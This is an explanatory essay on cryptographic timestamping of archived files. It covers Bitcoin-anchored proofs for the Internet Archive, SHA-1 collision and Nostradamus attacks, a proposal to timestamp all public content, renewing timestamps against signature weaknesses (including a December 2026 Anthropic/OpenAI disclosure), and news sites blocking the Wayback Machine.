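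Todd imagines a corrupt administrator who adds a fake document to the Archive and labels it as a 2008 upload. The genuine files have timestamps, so the lack of one would expose the fake. This protection begins only in 2017, because a fake inserted in 2016 would have received a genuine 2017 timestamp along with everything else.

The collection also had gaps. Todd at first mistakenly left out one year and parts of two others, and some files lacked the date field that the program searched for. The larger problem was web pages. The Wayback Machine had by then captured more than half a trillion pages and other web objects. The Archive stores web pages in bulk files, many of which it doesn't release, and a timestamp on a bulk file is inconvenient for proving the date of a single page.

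Around March 2024, a Mastodon user, verpcr, noted that the website with the timestamps had been down for over five years and asked whether there had been any progress with the Archive. Todd replied that there had been none, and that some people at the Archive reportedly wanted nothing to do with Bitcoin.

The root is still in Bitcoin's ledger, but it is of little use without the other hashes in each proof. Those hashes would be very difficult to rebuild, because the last one in a proof summarizes about half the tree, which is hundreds of millions of files. Anyone who saved a proof in 2017 can still use it. Keeping a proof beside its file is therefore safer than relying on a central database.

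### Is SHA-1 good enough?

The strongest hashes the Archive published used SHA-1, an older function that researchers had broken a few months earlier by finding a collision, two different files with the same hash. Todd argues that this doesn't matter for timestamps. Someone making a collision has to create both files together, so both existed by the date of the timestamp. A forger who wanted to backdate a new file would need to match the hash of an existing one, which nobody can do with SHA-1.

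The argument is sound if the file's creator was honest, but a dishonest creator can prepare several files with the same hash and later reveal whichever is most useful. In 2007 three cryptographers published one hash, made with the even weaker function MD5, as their prediction of the 2008 US presidential election. They had prepared 12 documents with that hash, each naming a different winner. All 12 existed in 2007, so the date was true, but revealing the document with the right name would not have shown that they had predicted the winner.

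In 2006, John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno described a more serious threat, the Nostradamus attack, in which the forger publishes a hash first and writes the document afterwards. SHA-1 reads a file in blocks and carries a short internal state from each block to the next. The forger prepares a huge number of states that all lead to the published hash. After an event, the forger writes a "prediction" of it and searches for a block of meaningless data that connects this text to one of the prepared states. Unlike an ordinary collision, this would break the timestamp itself, because the text would be newer than its proved date.

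The attack still takes far too much computation with SHA-1. If the forger prepares 2⁵² of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible states, finding the connecting block takes about 2¹⁰⁸ attempts, or about 10,000 years at 10²¹ attempts a second, roughly the speed of the whole Bitcoin network. The known weaknesses in SHA-1 reduce the computation needed for the preparation but don't shorten this search.

Todd's conclusion holds for nearly everything in the Archive, since hardly anyone who uploaded a file before 2017 was preparing a fraud of this kind. There is no good reason to use SHA-1 for new timestamps, because SHA-256 takes almost no extra computation. Even with SHA-256, someone can still timestamp 12 predictions separately and reveal only the correct one.

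### A proposal to timestamp everything public

In 2023 Svensson proposed timestamping all public content, starting with a large archive, for less than $100,000 a year. Svensson argued that programs for making fakes may improve faster than programs for detecting them. If a photograph has a 2023 timestamp, a sceptic in 2040 only has to consider whether the forgery tools of 2023 could have produced it, and can use the detection tools of 2040 to check.

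Storing the hashes would be cheap. Svensson assumed 780 billion items with 64 bytes of hashes each, or about 50 terabytes. At 2023 prices of $7.50 to $14.50 per terabyte, the disks would cost $375 to $725, not including backups.

Critics replied that the main cost would be staff, since even one engineer would cost $130,000 to $250,000 a year. Svensson accepted that the budget was rough and covered mainly hardware. Another objection was that computing the hashes would require reading all of the Internet Archive's data, more than 100 petabytes. At one gigabyte a second this would take about three years, but 100 machines could do it in 12 days. Using hashes that an archive has already published, as Todd did, would make this reading unnecessary.

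Edits are a harder problem. If an author corrects a typo in a blog post, the new version no longer matches the timestamp. An image-hosting site could break millions of matches at once by compressing its pictures more efficiently. Svensson answered that the new file really is new. Its owner can produce the old version, prove its date, and let others judge whether the difference matters.

That answer works only if somebody has kept the old version. One critic therefore argued that the scheme would depend on archives anyway, and that people who trust an archive don't need its files timestamped. But a future government could put pressure on an archive that is trustworthy now, or hackers could break into it. Kirchner and colleagues mention that attackers stole the login details of 31 million Internet Archive users in October 2024.

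Critics also doubted that a missing timestamp would ever look suspicious, because most people would not bother to make one. That is a good reason not to treat unstamped files as fakes, but it doesn't make a timestamp less useful to someone who has one.

On balance, the proposal makes most sense as an inexpensive safeguard for archives, and much less sense as a way to verify the live web. An archive could begin with the material people are most likely to fake, such as photographs of political leaders. It could also sign and timestamp its list of capture dates, so that somebody who took over the archive in 2035 could not change what the archive had recorded in 2026 about a page from 2019.

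### What a timestamp can't prove

A timestamp can't prove that a file existed before the timestamp was made. If someone timestamps the August 2022 Wikipedia dump in December 2026, they still need other evidence that it dates from 2022, such as copies that other people downloaded at the time.

Suppose a photo archive scans a negative from 1992 and timestamps the scan in 2026. Decades later, nobody could plausibly claim that an image generator from 2030 had made it, but the evidence for the 1992 date would still be the negative and the photographer's records. Starling Lab advises archivists to timestamp everything they hold, and says the best time to start was 20 years ago. The longer an archive waits to timestamp a photo from before AI, the more image generators a skeptic could suspect of having made it.

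A timestamp also doesn't show that a file is truthful. Todd points out that someone who had known about Bitcoin's release in advance could have prepared fake evidence in 2008 and given it genuine timestamps. In an earlier post announcing OpenTimestamps, Todd gives the example of a gallery's sales receipt for a painting. A timestamp can't prove that the receipt is valid, but it can prove that no one invented it after a dispute began.

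Timestamps also do little to show that a test question is new, because anyone can timestamp an old question today. Adding the hash of the latest Bitcoin block to the question shows that the combination was made after that block, but the question itself could still be older.

### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

Signatures and hash functions can become insecure, so a timestamp may not last as long as the file it protects. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, describes how to renew one. Suppose a service signs a timestamp in 2026 and its signature method becomes easy to forge in 2031. If the file's owner gets a new timestamp on the old one in 2030, using a stronger method, the new timestamp proves that the old one existed before forging it became easy. A renewal in 2032 would not prove this, because the "2026" timestamp could by then be a recent fake.

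If just the signature method is becoming weak, the owner only needs to renew the timestamp. But if the hash function is failing, the owner has to compute new hashes from the original files and timestamp them together with the old proofs. Anyone who kept only the hashes can't do this.

Signatures will probably need replacing before hash functions do, because large quantum computers could break the common signature methods but pose much less of a threat to hash functions. The list of algorithms approved for US national security systems keeps two hash functions from the same family as SHA-256, but replaces older signature methods with ML-DSA, which should withstand quantum computers (Stern, 2026). A presidential order of June 2026 requires important government systems to adopt quantum-safe signatures by the end of 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for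 dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026).

Signed timestamps therefore need attention sooner than Bitcoin ones. Bitcoin also uses signatures, but they control who can spend the coins. Someone who could forge them might steal money, but would still have to redo the later blocks to change an old date.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Signatures may be at risk before quantum computers can break them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm. It says there is no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's new post-quantum standards are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

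The statement doesn't imply that old timestamps have failed, and it gives some indirect reassurance about hash functions. One of the post-quantum standards is a signature method built entirely from hash functions, including SHA-256. If that standard is unaffected, then probably nobody can yet construct a file to match an existing hash, which is the property timestamps need most.

Three days later, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the weakness was in a version of elliptic curve cryptography and could be exploited without a quantum computer. Many digital signatures use elliptic curves. If the report is right, timestamps signed with the affected version need renewal, but others may not.

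Anthropic says the weaknesses have always existed. The companies are not publishing exactly when they found them, and somebody else may have found them earlier. This is troubling for timestamps because renewal works only if the old signature was still secure at the time, and nobody outside the companies can now be sure when the affected algorithm stopped being secure. Anyone with valuable signed timestamps should add a Bitcoin timestamp and a post-quantum signature now, without waiting to learn which algorithm is affected.

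### News sites that block the archive

A timestamp can't help prove a page's date if nobody saves the page. Lozo (2026) reports in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* that 23 news organisations, including the New York Times, were among 241 sites blocking the Wayback Machine in April 2026. They wanted to stop AI developers from training on archived articles. By May, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were blocking the Archive.

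Many of the blocked pages will eventually disappear. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a study of 27.3 million web addresses from the Wayback Machine, about 65% of which no longer worked in 2023. If a publisher quietly rewrites an article from 2026, there may be no outside copy to reveal the change. Researchers who want dated news text will have to rely on the publisher's word for when it was written.

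Publishers could preserve much of this evidence without giving away any articles. A newspaper could compute a hash of each article every night, put the hashes into a tree and timestamp the root. AI developers can't train on a hash, but the newspaper could later prove that an article from its private archive existed by a given date. Readers would still depend on the newspaper to produce the original, and it could refuse if the original was embarrassing. A library could solve that problem by holding sealed copies for later release.
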